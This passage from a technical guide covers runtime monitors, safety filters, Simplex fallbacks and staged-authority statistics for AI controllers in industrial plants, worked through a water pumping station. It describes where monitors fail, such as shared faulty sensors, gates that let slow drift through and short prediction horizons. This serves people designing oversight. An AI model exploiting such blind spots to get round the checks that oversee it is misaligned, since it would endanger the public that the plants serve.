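Engineers can make the limits depend on the situation, for example by raising the minimum speed as the level falls. This is much safer, but the limits are then only as reliable as the level gauge.

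### Filters that alter unsafe commands

A safety filter calculates what each command would do to the process and changes the command only as much as needed to keep the process safe. Many filters use a control barrier function. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed the method for use in cars and demonstrated it on cruise control and lane keeping.

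The designer first chooses a function *h*(*x*) of the state *x* that is zero or more when the process is safe and negative when it is not. For the reservoir, *h* can be the level minus 2.0 m, which is the remaining margin. A command *u* passes the filter if

$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

The left side is the rate at which the margin would change under that command. On the right, α is a function that is zero when the margin is zero and grows with it. The margin may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, and may not shrink at all once it reaches zero. If the AI's command fails the test, the filter replaces it with the closest one that passes. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) writes this as

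$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u-u_{\text{AI}}\rVert^{2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot{h}(x,u)\ge-\alpha(h(x))$$

Suppose the station's engineers set α to half the margin per hour. At a level of 2.4 m the margin is 0.4 m, so the level may fall by at most 0.2 m an hour, which is a net outflow of 200 cubic metres an hour. If the town is using 500 and the AI requests a delivery of only 200, the filter raises the delivery to 300. At 2.1 m the filter allows a net outflow of 50, and at 2.0 m the pump has to deliver everything the town uses.

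*h* is a control barrier function only if at least one command passes the test in every safe state. A real station may not meet this condition. If the town uses more water than the pumps can deliver, there may be no command that passes. If the main pump has tripped, the filter's command for more water will have no effect. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, add that the calculation may not finish in time on a small computer. Near the boundary, small fluctuations can also turn the filter on and off many times a second, which wears out the equipment.

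A safety filter that works as designed can still stop a system from reaching its target. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed controllers that would always reach their target without a filter. With a filter added, some of these systems came to rest at the edge of the safe region, and others could circle endlessly or drift away without limit. A robot whose target lies behind an obstacle can get stuck at the edge because its controller keeps pushing it forward while the filter holds it back.

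The reservoir has a simpler version of the problem. If the AI always tries to pump as little as possible, the filter lets the level fall from 3.0 m to about 2.14 m in four hours and 2.02 m in eight, which uses up 98% of the reserve even though every command is safe.

### Simplex and the recoverable region

The AI, monitor and old controller that Winther and Fredriksen describe form a Simplex design. The AI's commands go through unchanged until the process approaches an unsafe state, when the monitor switches control to the old controller, which serves as the fallback. Researchers proposed the design in the 1990s to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the fallback controller can be much less capable than the AI. The fallback may use more electricity or run the process more slowly,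 as long as it keeps the process safe.

The monitor has to check whether the system is in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can still keep it safe. This region is smaller than the safe region. A level of 2.05 m is safe, but if the main pump has stopped and the standby needs ten minutes to start, the level may drop below 2.0 m before any water arrives. The monitor therefore has to switch to the fallback while the process is still recoverable, and early enough that the AI's next command can't push it out of the region.

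For most machines, nobody can calculate the recoverable region exactly. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, approximated it for a balancing pendulum with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere that they fitted inside the true region:

$$x^{\mathsf T}Px<1$$

Here *x* contains the pendulum's two angles and their rates of change, measured from the balance point, and the matrix *P* sets the ellipsoid's shape. The result is 0 at the balance point and 1 at the ellipsoid's edge. If the ellipsoid is too small, the monitor replaces the AI unnecessarily, but if it is too large, the AI can move the pendulum to a state from which the fallback cannot rebalance it.

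### The switch point at the pumping station

The reservoir is simple enough to calculate by hand. Suppose the town draws up to 600 cubic metres an hour, and the AI's worst mistake is to stop the main pump in a way that trips it. The level then falls by 0.6 m an hour. The fallback controller starts the standby pump, which can supply the full 600 but delivers nothing for the first ten minutes. During those ten minutes the reservoir loses 0.1 m. The gauge may also read 0.05 m too high. The monitor therefore has to switch at

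2.00 m + 0.10 m + 0.05 m = 2.15 m

When the gauge reads 2.15 m, the true level may be 2.10 m, in which case it would fall to 2.00 m just as the standby begins to deliver. This calculation leaves no margin for other delays or errors. If the monitor reads the gauge only every five minutes, for example, the level can fall another 0.05 m before the monitor reacts, so the switch point has to rise to 2.20 m.

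The largest assumption is that the standby pump starts. If it doesn't, and a technician needs two hours to get there and start it, the reservoir falls 1.2 m at the worst outflow. The switch point would then have to be 3.25 m, above the normal level of 3.0 m. No monitor could protect the station in that case, because even a full reservoir would fall too low before the technician started the pump. The owner would need a second standby pump or more storage. At a milder shortfall of 100 cubic metres an hour, the level would fall only 0.2 m in the same two hours, and a switch point of 2.25 m would be enough.

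A switch point of 2.15 m protects safety but not the reserve, because the monitor never acts if the AI runs the reservoir at 2.2 m every day. An owner who wants to keep the reserve needs a second, higher limit.

### Tests on a pendulum and two robots

Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex on physical equipment. They ran the AI and the fallback on the same chip, separated by a hypervisor, which is software that divides a computer into isolated parts. If the part running the AI crashes or suffers a cyber attack, the monitor and the fallback should therefore keep running. A power failure would still stop both parts because they share the chip.

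The researchers' first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a rotating arm, which falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. A small neural network kept the pole upright. When the researchers gave the pole a strong push, the network drove it towards instability, and the monitor switched to a conventional controller, which steadied it. The network then took over again.

The network had four milliseconds to respond, and its slowest response in 10,000 measurements took 3.98 milliseconds. At four milliseconds per cycle, 10,000 cycles take only 40 seconds, so regular use would probably produce some late responses. The monitor switches to the fallback when a response is missing, so late responses should reduce performance without compromising safety.

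The second machine was a wheeled rover that drove itself along a 20-metre corridor. Its protection was a speed limit that depended on the distance to the nearest obstacle. The limit was 1.5 metres a second in the outer zone and 1 metre a second in the middle zone. In the inner zone, the rover stopped until a person released it. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the stop command came within 100 milliseconds. The researchers also doubled the AI's speed commands to imitate a cyber attack. The rover swayed from side to side, but the limits slowed it and it reached the end without an emergency stop. These runs show that the mechanism works, but they are too few to give a failure rate.

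Nesti and colleagues did not have the monitor predict the next state, to save computing time. They point out that a guarantee requires this prediction, because a single bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable region. This never happened in their tests.

Jäger and colleagues show how much can depend on that prediction. Their delivery robot had to stay within one metre of its path while the researchers injected faults into its main controller. The monitor predicted the robot's position one or more 0.05-second control cycles ahead and switched to the fallback if the fallback could not recover from the predicted position. Looking one cycle ahead kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs of a simulation based on the same equations as the safety proof, but the physical robot behaved very differently.

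| How far ahead the monitor looked | Largest deviation on the physical robot, across nine settings |
|---|---|
| 1 cycle (0.05 s) | 5.4 to 11.4 m |
| 5 cycles (0.25 s) | 1.3 to 2.3 m |
| 10 cycles (0.5 s) | 0.6 to 1.1 m |
| 15 cycles (0.75 s) | 0.4 to 0.7 m |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and sensor noise. In a more realistic simulator that included them, ten cycles appeared to be enough, but the physical robot still broke the limit three times at that setting. All three failures happened when the monitor could choose between two fallback controllers, a slow one that could recover from larger deviations and a fast one that returned to the path sooner. Having both added a way to fail and brought only a small gain in simulation, where the main controller stayed in charge until the robot was on average 0.44 m off its path, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m for each fallback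 alone.

The same could happen at a chemical plant whose engineers have proved on paper that the fallback will take over in time. They would still have to test the handover on the real equipment and add a margin for what the model leaves out. Even the 15-cycle result is based on only about five to ten faults per setting.

### A language model behind a safety gate

In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) put a language model in charge of a simulated distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Every five minutes the model chose purity targets for the products at the top and bottom of the column, and conventional controllers adjusted the flows to meet them. Before each target took effect, a safety gate ran a copy of the simulation 30 minutes ahead and checked it against nine limits. If the copy broke a limit,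 the gate rejected the target and kept the last one it had accepted.

Without the gate, in six of ten runs at one operating point, the language model mistook the drifting purity after a disturbance for its new target and followed it further and further from the specification. The gate cut the worst accumulated error from 11.46 to 0.774. A conventional controller that plans ahead with a model of the column scored about 0.38 on the same kind of task.

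The gate limited the damage but did not undo it. It let the first steps of the drift through because each was safe for the next 30 minutes. By the time it began blocking steps, the last accepted target was already wrong, so the gate held the column at the wrong purity. None of the runs that Rosenthal checked for recovery returned to specification within the hour. At the pumping station, a gate that checks only the next 30 minutes would let an AI lower the reservoir a few centimetres at a time.

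Adding a single instruction to the language model's prompt worked better: it prevented the drift in all ten runs and cut the error to 0.126. But an engineer can write such an instruction only after discovering the mistake, whereas the gate also limits mistakes nobody has foreseen.

In the main test, the gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals. Of these, 318 blocks replaced a harmful target with the correct one. Another 221 had no effect because the gate rejected the correct target and then replaced it with the same target. The remaining 51 ended the run because the gate had not yet accepted a target to fall back on.

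The choice of limits caused 534 of the 590 blocks. The specification called for 99% purity at the top of the column, and the gate's upper limit was also 99%, so the slightest overshoot counted as a violation. At one operating point where the language model behaved well without the gate, all 50 runs ended at the first proposal, although that proposal was the specification itself. Rosenthal's main remedy is to set the target slightly inside the limit.

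The test also favoured the gate by letting it make predictions with an exact copy of the simulated column. A real plant would differ from any model of it, as the delivery robot did. The language model brought the column to its target from an unusual starting point with about a third of the conventional controller's error, but it was about ten times worse at coping with disturbances. An owner could reasonably use the language model for unusual starting points and leave disturbances to the conventional controller.

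### Learned control of a plasma and a heating network

Some teams limit how long the AI has control. A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion research machine that confines hot plasma with magnets. In some tokamaks, the plasma tends to drift up or down, which grows worse within milliseconds and can damage the vessel. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) let a learned controller take over for a short, fixed period in each of more than ten discharges. The usual controller ran the plasma before and after.

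The comparison used adjacent 100-millisecond periods, one for each controller, in each of seven discharges. Both controllers typically kept the plasma within 1 to 5 mm of its target on average, and the learned controller used less coil voltage every time. Using adjacent periods helps make the comparison fair, but it covers only 0.7 seconds of AI control in total.

In one discharge, the AI was still in control when the plasma current began to fall. Conditions no longer matched its training, and the plasma drifted and oscillated more. The AI kept control until its fixed period ended. A fixed period limits how long a mistake can last and is a sensible way to begin, but a monitor that responded to the plasma's position could have ended AI control sooner.

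Even in much slower processes, a fallback can react too late to protect the service. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* describes an AI that ran a factory's heating network. During production, a rule-based controller took over whenever the temperature in the middle of a storage tank left the 45 to 85°C range, and the AI resumed control once the temperature returned to that range.

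| | Rules, simulated | AI, simulated | Rules, real | AI, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |

The simulations covered 90 days and the real runs only three, from different starting conditions, so small differences between them mean little. Even so, a simulated saving of 18% became a slight extra cost in the real runs, and the heat supply fell well short of its target. The fallback was not designed to prevent this. It took over at 45°C, far below the 70°C at which the network was supposed to deliver heat during production. The pumping station has a similar gap between its normal level of 3.0 m and its switch point of 2.15 m.

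### From advice to direct control in industry

Google expanded AI's authority over its data centre cooling in two steps. In 2016 its subsidiary DeepMind introduced a system that recommended settings, and Google reported that it cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. In 2018 Google announced that the AI was controlling the equipment directly, updating the settings every five minutes. The settings had to fall within limits chosen by the operators and then pass a second check by the local control system. Operators could return to conventional rules at any time.

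Google put the average saving under direct control at about 30%. It had deliberately restricted the AI to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings. All these figures come from Google, which built and used the system. Overheated servers are also more likely to cost money than to endanger people, so the case is weaker evidence for a plant where a mistake can injure someone.

A distillation column at ENEOS Materials in Yokkaichi, Japan, provides an example from a more hazardous industry. The column purifies butadiene, a flammable ingredient of synthetic rubber. Conventional controllers had not managed to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, so operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* recounts a 2026 conference talk by Yoshiro Sakura, an ENEOS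 Materials manager, on how AI took over these adjustments.

The AI first learned on a simulator that engineers had built from plant data. Engineers then reviewed its choices and retrained it when they could not explain them. For the next six months, operators entered the AI's settings by hand if they agreed with them. The AI then set the valves itself for 35 days, starting on 17 January 2022. Rule-based limits constrained it, the plant's alarms and automatic shutdowns stayed active, and operators could switch it off.

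In *"A world's first" is now routine*, a page by the AI's supplier, Yokogawa, plant staff recall that several operators phoned during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had never considered. The staff say the operators later became comfortable with it.

Yokogawa (2023) and ENEOS Materials jointly announced that the AI had become a permanent part of the plant. ENEOS Materials, the plant's operator, has therefore publicly endorsed the main results, although some of the two companies' claims are better supported by the public record than others.

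| Claim | Who made it | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI controlled the column for 35 days | Both companies | A field test with stated dates |
| It used 40% less steam | Both companies | A comparison with manual control, counting only the steam used to hold the liquid level |
| It was the first learned controller that a plant formally adopted for direct control | Both companies | A search of public sources by IoT Analytics, a market research firm |
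| It has run for more than four years without problems caused by the model | Sakura of ENEOS Materials | A talk at Yokogawa's customer conference, in coverage that Yokogawa sponsored |

The joint announcement says the same AI model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. That claim is hard to assess because Yokogawa's later page describes a new, more stable version that began work in April 2022, after such a shutdown. Both accounts can be true if the old model still worked and the companies improved it anyway, but then the year of stable operation is not evidence about one unchanged model.

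Staff at Yokkaichi say they can simply stop the AI and return to normal operation. For these two valves, however, normal operation meant an operator adjusting them every 15 minutes, because conventional control could not do the job. After four years with the AI, that fallback depends on a manual skill that operators may seldom practise. The published accounts contain no figures on how often operators have taken over or how well they did.

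In 2025, Yokogawa announced that several of its AI agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. By the company's own figures, the process used 10 to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases.

### A faulty sensor shared by the AI and the monitor

A monitor gives little protection if it receives the same wrong reading as the AI. If the station's only level gauge sticks at 2.6 m while the reservoir drains, the reading gives the AI no reason to pump faster and the monitor no reason to switch to the fallback. Even if the fallback did take over, it would have the same false reading.

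Nesti and colleagues' rover has this weakness because its AI, monitor and fallback all use distances from one laser scanner. The researchers recorded no missed obstacles, but they note that a faulty or deceived scanner could cause one. They recommend a separate check for sensor faults but leave it outside their study.

The best remedy at the station is a second gauge that works on a different principle, such as a pressure sensor at the bottom of the reservoir alongside an ultrasonic one above the water. Two gauges of the same type could both fail in the same frost. The monitor can also check the level reading against the flow meters. At a net outflow of 600 cubic metres an hour, the level should fall by 10 cm in ten minutes, so if the reading stays the same, the gauge may be faulty.

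The switch point has to allow for the time this check takes. If the gauge sticks just above the switch point and the monitor needs ten minutes to detect it, the reservoir loses another 0.1 m before the standby begins starting up, so the switch point has to rise from 2.15 m to 2.25 m.

### A fallback that rarely runs

The better the AI is, the less often the fallback runs, so a fault in the fallback can stay hidden for longer. Suppose the fallback is a standby pump that develops a hidden fault once every five years on average. If staff test it once a year, it will be out of order without anyone knowing about 9% of the time. With monthly tests, the figure falls below 1%.

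The old controller can also become outdated without breaking, if nobody adjusts its settings when the town's demand or the pump changes. Like an AI in shadow running, it may need a continuous feed of the pump's actual speed, or its first command after taking over may be far too high or too low.

A good test should include the handover as well as the pump. To avoid draining the reservoir to 2.15 m, the staff can temporarily raise the switch point to 2.9 m, let the level fall to it, and time how long the standby takes to deliver water. If it takes 15 minutes instead of ten, the normal switch point has to be 2.20 m.

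Some systems can't use this design. *RADICS* (Wheatman, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a study of AI-controlled traffic lights, sets two conditions. The AI must not be able to cause a total failure with a single decision, and there must be an alternative controller that is either provably safe or already accepted in practice. The reservoir meets the first condition because it drains slowly, but the pressure in the main may not, so the station keeps its separate pressure shutdown.

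### Repeated switching

If the AI can't handle a situation, handing control back to it may only restart the problem. For example, the level falls to 2.15 m, the fallback raises it to 2.16 m, and then the AI takes over and lowers it again. Each cycle starts and stops a large pump, and many pump motors tolerate only a few starts an hour.

The usual solution is to return control to the AI only when the system is in a much better state than the one that triggered the fallback. On the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues switched to the fallback when the instability index reached 1 and returned control to the AI only below 0.1. The station could return control at 2.8 m. If the standby delivers 100 cubic metres an hour more than the town uses, refilling from 2.15 m to 2.8 m takes six and a half hours.

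Another method is to set a minimum time in fallback. Wheatman and colleagues used 60 seconds for their traffic lights. Neither method helps if the cause of the fallback is still present when the AI resumes control, so the station could also require an engineer's approval after the second switch in a day.

Some designers avoid abrupt switches by gradually blending the two controllers' commands. Jäger and colleagues warn that this is hard to prove safe, because the two commands may cancel each other out. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the averaged command sends the vehicle straight into it.

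Even a well-timed switch doesn't undo the harm done before it. Wheatman and colleagues simulated four junctions controlled by an AI trained on evenly distributed traffic. The AI performed badly when they cut the traffic on seven of the eight roads into the area for five minutes.

| Controller | Average speed over the whole test (m/s) | Average speed during the unusual traffic (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
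| Conventional timer | 5.65 | 5.90 |
| AI alone | 5.53 | 3.42 |
| AI with a monitor and the timer as fallback | 5.76 | 4.66 |
| The same, with a second monitor that predicts trouble | 5.94 | 5.06 |

With both monitors, the AI system was faster than the timer overall. It was still slower during the disturbance, because traffic had begun to back up before the timer took over. The researchers acknowledge that the AI had too little training, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other systems. But owners who care about resilience have to watch for this pattern, in which the average improves while the worst five minutes become worse than they would have been without AI.

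### Limits that cancel the benefit

Very strict limits can prevent most of these problems, but they may leave the AI with nothing useful to do. In three of Rosenthal's five scenarios at the column's normal operating point, the gate blocked 11 of the language model's 12 proposals in every run. The column ran well because the language model was no longer controlling it. A fixed target would have given the same performance without the cost of an AI and a gate.

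At the pumping station, the minimum allowed water level determines how much the AI can save. Suppose it saves money by letting the level fall while electricity is expensive and refilling the reservoir at night. It can move 850 cubic metres of pumping to cheaper hours if the minimum is 2.15 m, but only 200 if it is 2.8 m.

The water the AI can draw down to make savings is also the town's reserve. With the limit at 2.8 m, the station always has at least eight hours of supply at a shortfall of 100 cubic metres an hour, but at 2.15 m it may have only an hour and a half. Better equipment doesn't remove this conflict. A standby pump that starts in two minutes would lower the safe switch point to 2.07 m, but if the AI used the extra room, the town would have even less water when something else went wrong.

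## How much evidence justifies the next stage

The pumping station's AI now has limits, a monitor and a fallback controller, but the owner still has to decide how long the AI must run without trouble before it gets more authority. Intuition is a poor guide because a year without a failure proves fairly little, even though it sounds impressive.

### Counting hours without a failure

Suppose the owner counts each time the monitor has to take control from the AI as a failure, and accepts at most one failure in 10,000 hours, or about one every 14 months. An AI that fails more often than this is unlikely to pass a long enough test, although no test can prove that an AI meets the limit.

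If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, the owner needs enough trials that a system failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean run:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

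The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. If each hour counts as a trial and the limit is one takeover in 10,000 hours, the AI has to run for about 30,000 hours without a takeover. At one site, that takes 3.4 years.

The 95% means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It is easily misread as a 95% probability that this particular AI meets the target.

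Good systems can also easily fail the test. An AI that causes one takeover in 30,000 hours is three times better than required, but it has only a 37% chance of a clean run of that length. If it has one takeover, the owner can still make the same claim after a total of about 47,000 hours, or 5.4 years. The owner must not restart the clock after every takeover and report only the final clean run. An AI at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each attempt, so after 14 attempts it is more likely than not to have passed at least once.

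For cars, the amount of test driving required is impractical. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without one to support the claim that they are at least as safe. That would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, 12.5 years (Strigini, 2021).

### Counting what the owner already knows

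The 3/*p* rule leaves out everything the owner learned before the test, such as results from the simulator and the hardware rig. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence. The owner starts with a prior, a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it as hours without failure accumulate. But nobody can justify a complete prior. Analysts often choose one for mathematical convenience, which adds assumptions that nobody has evidence for. When the data contain few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the result.

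Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states a target failure rate below the limit, a confidence that the system has reached it, and the lowest failure rate that is physically possible. This last figure hardly matters while there are no failures. Of all the priors that fit these statements, the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

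That least favourable prior has a simple form. It puts all the good systems exactly at the goal, where they are as bad as a good system can be. It puts all the bad ones just above the limit, because a system that is barely too unreliable is the hardest to expose, whereas a terrible one would soon fail. If θ is the assessor's initial confidence, ε the goal and *p* the limit, the confidence after *n* clean hours is

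$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

The table applies this to the station with a goal of one takeover in 100,000 hours, ten times better than the limit.

| Confidence beforehand that the AI meets the goal | Clean hours needed for 95% confidence in the limit | Time at one site |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8,300 | 11 months |
| 80% | 17,300 | 2 years |
| 50% | 32,700 | 3.7 years |
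| 10% | 57,100 | 6.5 years |

Strong prior evidence greatly reduces the testing needed, but weak prior evidence requires a longer test than the 3/*p* rule does. Zhao and colleagues found the same for cars. An assessor who was 90% sure that a car was a hundred times safer than human drivers needed 69 million miles of testing instead of 275 million, while one who was 10% sure needed 476 million.

However, no amount of failure-free operation can support a claim better than the goal, because the assessor has given no reason to believe in anything better. And 90% confidence is a lot to claim. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the share of similar systems, checked in a similar way, that later turned out to be as good as their developers thought. Even a small doubt can greatly increase the estimated risk. In an example by Strigini (2025), an analyst is 90% sure that a mission has a one in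 ten million chance of a mishap but allows a 10% chance that the true figure is one in a hundred. The overall risk is then about one in a thousand, almost all of it from the doubt.

The owner would struggle to defend 90% for takeovers at the pumping station, because they depend on a neural network that nobody can fully check. At 50%, the method saves nothing. The owner has a better case for 90% with the more serious event, the reservoir falling below 2.0 m, because the monitor and the fallback would also have to fail, and both are simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly.

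### Small deployments that support larger ones

To approve the next year of operation, it is enough for the owner to know that a mishap in that year is unlikely, so they may not need to know the failure rate. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how far ahead a record without mishaps lets an owner be confident of safe operation, a period it calls the confidence horizon.

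Their method needs one prior belief, the probability *P* that the system has no design fault that could cause a mishap. If there is such a fault, it causes a mishap with some unknown probability *q* per hour. After *T* hours without one, the chance of getting through another *kT* hours is

$$R=\frac{P+(1-P)(1-q)^{(k+1)T}}{P+(1-P)(1-q)^{T}}$$

Nobody knows *q*, so the method again uses the least favourable value. The worst case is a fault of intermediate frequency, because a frequent fault would already have appeared and a very rare one probably won't appear.

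Suppose the owner is 92% sure that the station's protection against a low reservoir has no design fault, and has run it for a year without a mishap. Given that clean year, the fault that would make a mishap most likely in the next five years is one that causes a mishap about once every 2.7 years. Such a fault had a 69% chance of causing no mishap in the first year and has an 84% chance of causing one in the next five. The clean year reduces the probability that this fault exists from 8% to 5.7%, so the chance of a mishap over the next five years is 84% of 5.7%, or just under 5%. The owner can therefore be 95% confident of five more years without a mishap.

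The horizon is always a multiple of past operation, and the multiple depends on the prior. For 95% confidence, Bishop and colleagues give these values:

| Prior confidence that there is no fault | Horizon, as a multiple of past operation | The same in calendar time, if the number of sites grows steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 82% | 1 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 3 | 1 |
| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |
| 93% | 10 | 2.3 |
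| 95% | 100 | 9 |

The horizons in the last column are shorter because a growing fleet accumulates operating time faster. In one of their examples, five vehicles run for two years in a closed site such as a mine. With a multiple of five, that record would cover the same five vehicles for another ten years. If the factory then adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon shrinks to ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months.

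A vendor could introduce the pump controller to fifty towns in this way. One clean year at the first station supports five more station-years, enough to run ten stations for six months. If those are also clean, the total of six station-years supports another 30, or about seven months at all fifty stations. The vendor extends the operating period again as clean hours accumulate. The chance of a mishap over the entire programme can't exceed 8%, because the owner was 92% confident at the start that the controller had no fault that could cause one.

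That ceiling also shows how much the method depends on the prior. A year without failures raised confidence only from 92% to 95%, and forecasting over a period a hundred times as long as the operating record requires starting confidence of about 95%. Experts have been badly wrong about such priors. Bishop and colleagues mention the control system of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which engineers approved for flight although it was certain to destroy the rocket.

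The method is a good fit for a waterworks, since the paper describes it as suitable for the whole life of simple systems in controlled surroundings. For ordinary cars, the paper recommends it only for early operation. The method covers whether any mishap happens, but not how many. The number matters when fifty towns are exposed to a common-cause failure, so the vendor should avoid updating all the stations at once.

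### When earlier evidence stops counting

A single mishap proves a fault exists, which reduces *P* to zero and ends the calculation. Smaller changes can also invalidate the record.

The most common change is a model update. Zhao and colleagues consider an old version of a car's software with 69 million clean miles and a new version that is probably no worse. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full and it needs none of its own. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs 19 million more miles. At 80% it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed, because the assessor started out 90% confident that the old version met its goal but knows only that the new one is probably no worse than the old.

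With the station's figures, if the old version has run for 8,300 clean hours, the new one needs about 2,400 hours at 99% and 21,900 at 80%. Retraining can correct one mistake and introduce another, so 99% is a bold claim for a neural network. The owner should compare the hours needed with those for testing the new version from scratch. Even if the monitor is unchanged, it may be worse at catching the new version's mistakes, so, as Bishop and colleagues point out, nobody can estimate how well a monitor works without considering the particular AI it guards.

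A move to a new site also makes earlier evidence count for less. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much a car's winter record is worth in summer, in the same city and with the same software. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, partly because difficult situations make up 9% of driving in summer and 14% in winter. Even so, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.

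For the pumping station, "no more dangerous" can be false. If the next town's reservoir has half the surface area, the level falls twice as fast, and a switch point that was safe at the first station may be too low at the second. *CUBICS* (2026) describes a related approach that lets the estimated failure rate depend on the conditions. An owner can apply this idea by counting clean hours separately for storms, dry summers and power cuts.

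Hours at the same site are not fully independent either. If the AI fails only in droughts, three wet years add 26,000 failure-free hours but no evidence about droughts. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if the assessor has any doubt about independence, a very long failure-free run eventually lowers confidence, because easy conditions become a more likely explanation for the record than a good system.

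### What the log leaves out

All these calculations assume that the log contains every failure and describes it well enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines what happens when that assumption fails. Its example is a monitor in a driverless car, which allows or overrides each planned manoeuvre and can fail by overriding a safe one or allowing a dangerous one. The paper compares an assessor whose log shows which kind of failure occurred with one whose log shows only that a failure occurred. Both assessors were 90% sure beforehand that the monitor made no more than one mistake in about nine billion decisions.

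The missing detail made no difference until a failure occurred. If one came after about 900 billion clean decisions, the assessor with the detailed log needed roughly ten trillion more to regain 95% confidence. With the coarse log, the assessor seemed to need only a thousandth of that. This assumes the assessor could state a minimum probability for each kind of failure. An assessor who could state one only for both kinds together would never regain that confidence, however long the monitor ran.

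An assessor can follow a conservative method correctly and still be too optimistic if the log doesn't record the type of each failure. A good monitor might almost never make one of the two types of mistake, so if a monitor does make it, that is strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. Without the failure types, the assessor can't tell whether this has happened. Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every mix of failures that fits the log and using the lowest confidence.

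The failure rates are illustrative and do not account for wrong labels or failures that never reach the log. If the station's log records only half of the takeovers, for example, the owner needs 60,000 clean hours instead of 30,000.

The log entry "fallback took over" at the pumping station could mean that the monitor stopped the reservoir from falling too far or that it reacted to a noisy gauge. If the monitor fails to act when it should, the log has no entry. To find these failures, someone has to compare the log with the level record and look for times when the reservoir fell too far and the fallback did not take over.

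### A stage gate for the pumping station

The gate between advisory use and bounded control needs the most evidence, because passing it lets the AI act on the pumps for the first time. The owner can't ask for 30,000 hours of real control before allowing any real control. The owner therefore requires simulated hours and live tests of the protection, and sets tight limits on the first period of control.

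| What has to be ready | Pass mark | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| AI in control | No takeovers in 30,000 hours of recorded demand | Reservoir simulator |
| AI on live data | One year with one fixed version, including every condition on the station's list, real or staged | Shadow running and advisory use |
| Handover to the fallback | 59 successes in a row, each delivering water within ten minutes | Live pumps, with the switch point temporarily raised |
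| Level readings | A stuck gauge detected within ten minutes | Hardware-in-the-loop rig |
| Operators | Each has completed a hand-control drill in the past three months | Live station |
| Resilience | Recovery from a staged fault is no slower than before the AI, even when the AI is off or has failed | Drills |
| Reserves | Normal level, standby pump and maintenance intervals unchanged | Station records |

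The 59 handovers come from the same formula as the 30,000 hours. If the fallback failed 5% of the time, it would have just under a 5% chance of 59 successes in a row. At one test a week, 59 handovers take nearly 14 months, so the owner should begin during shadow running. Twelve monthly tests would be less work but show only that the fallback fails less than 22% of the time.

Together, the two limits imply a tolerable risk. If the AI causes one takeover in 10,000 hours and the fallback fails in 5% of takeovers, both will fail together about once in 23 years of continuous operation, provided that their failures don't share a cause. The simulated hours are the weaker part of this estimate because they depend on the simulator's accuracy.

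For the first three months, the AI has to keep the reservoir above 2.8 m, and the monitor takes over if it doesn't. An operator is on site day and night. Even if the fallback fails at the worst outflow of 600 cubic metres an hour, the operator has 80 minutes before the level reaches 2.0 m.

The owner should write the stopping rules before the AI takes control, when nobody is yet under pressure to excuse a bad week.

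| Event | What happens to the AI | What has to happen before it regains control |
|---|---|---|
| It causes one takeover | Back to advisory use | Engineers find the cause and add the case to the tests |
| It causes two takeovers in three months | Back to shadow running | It passes the whole gate again |
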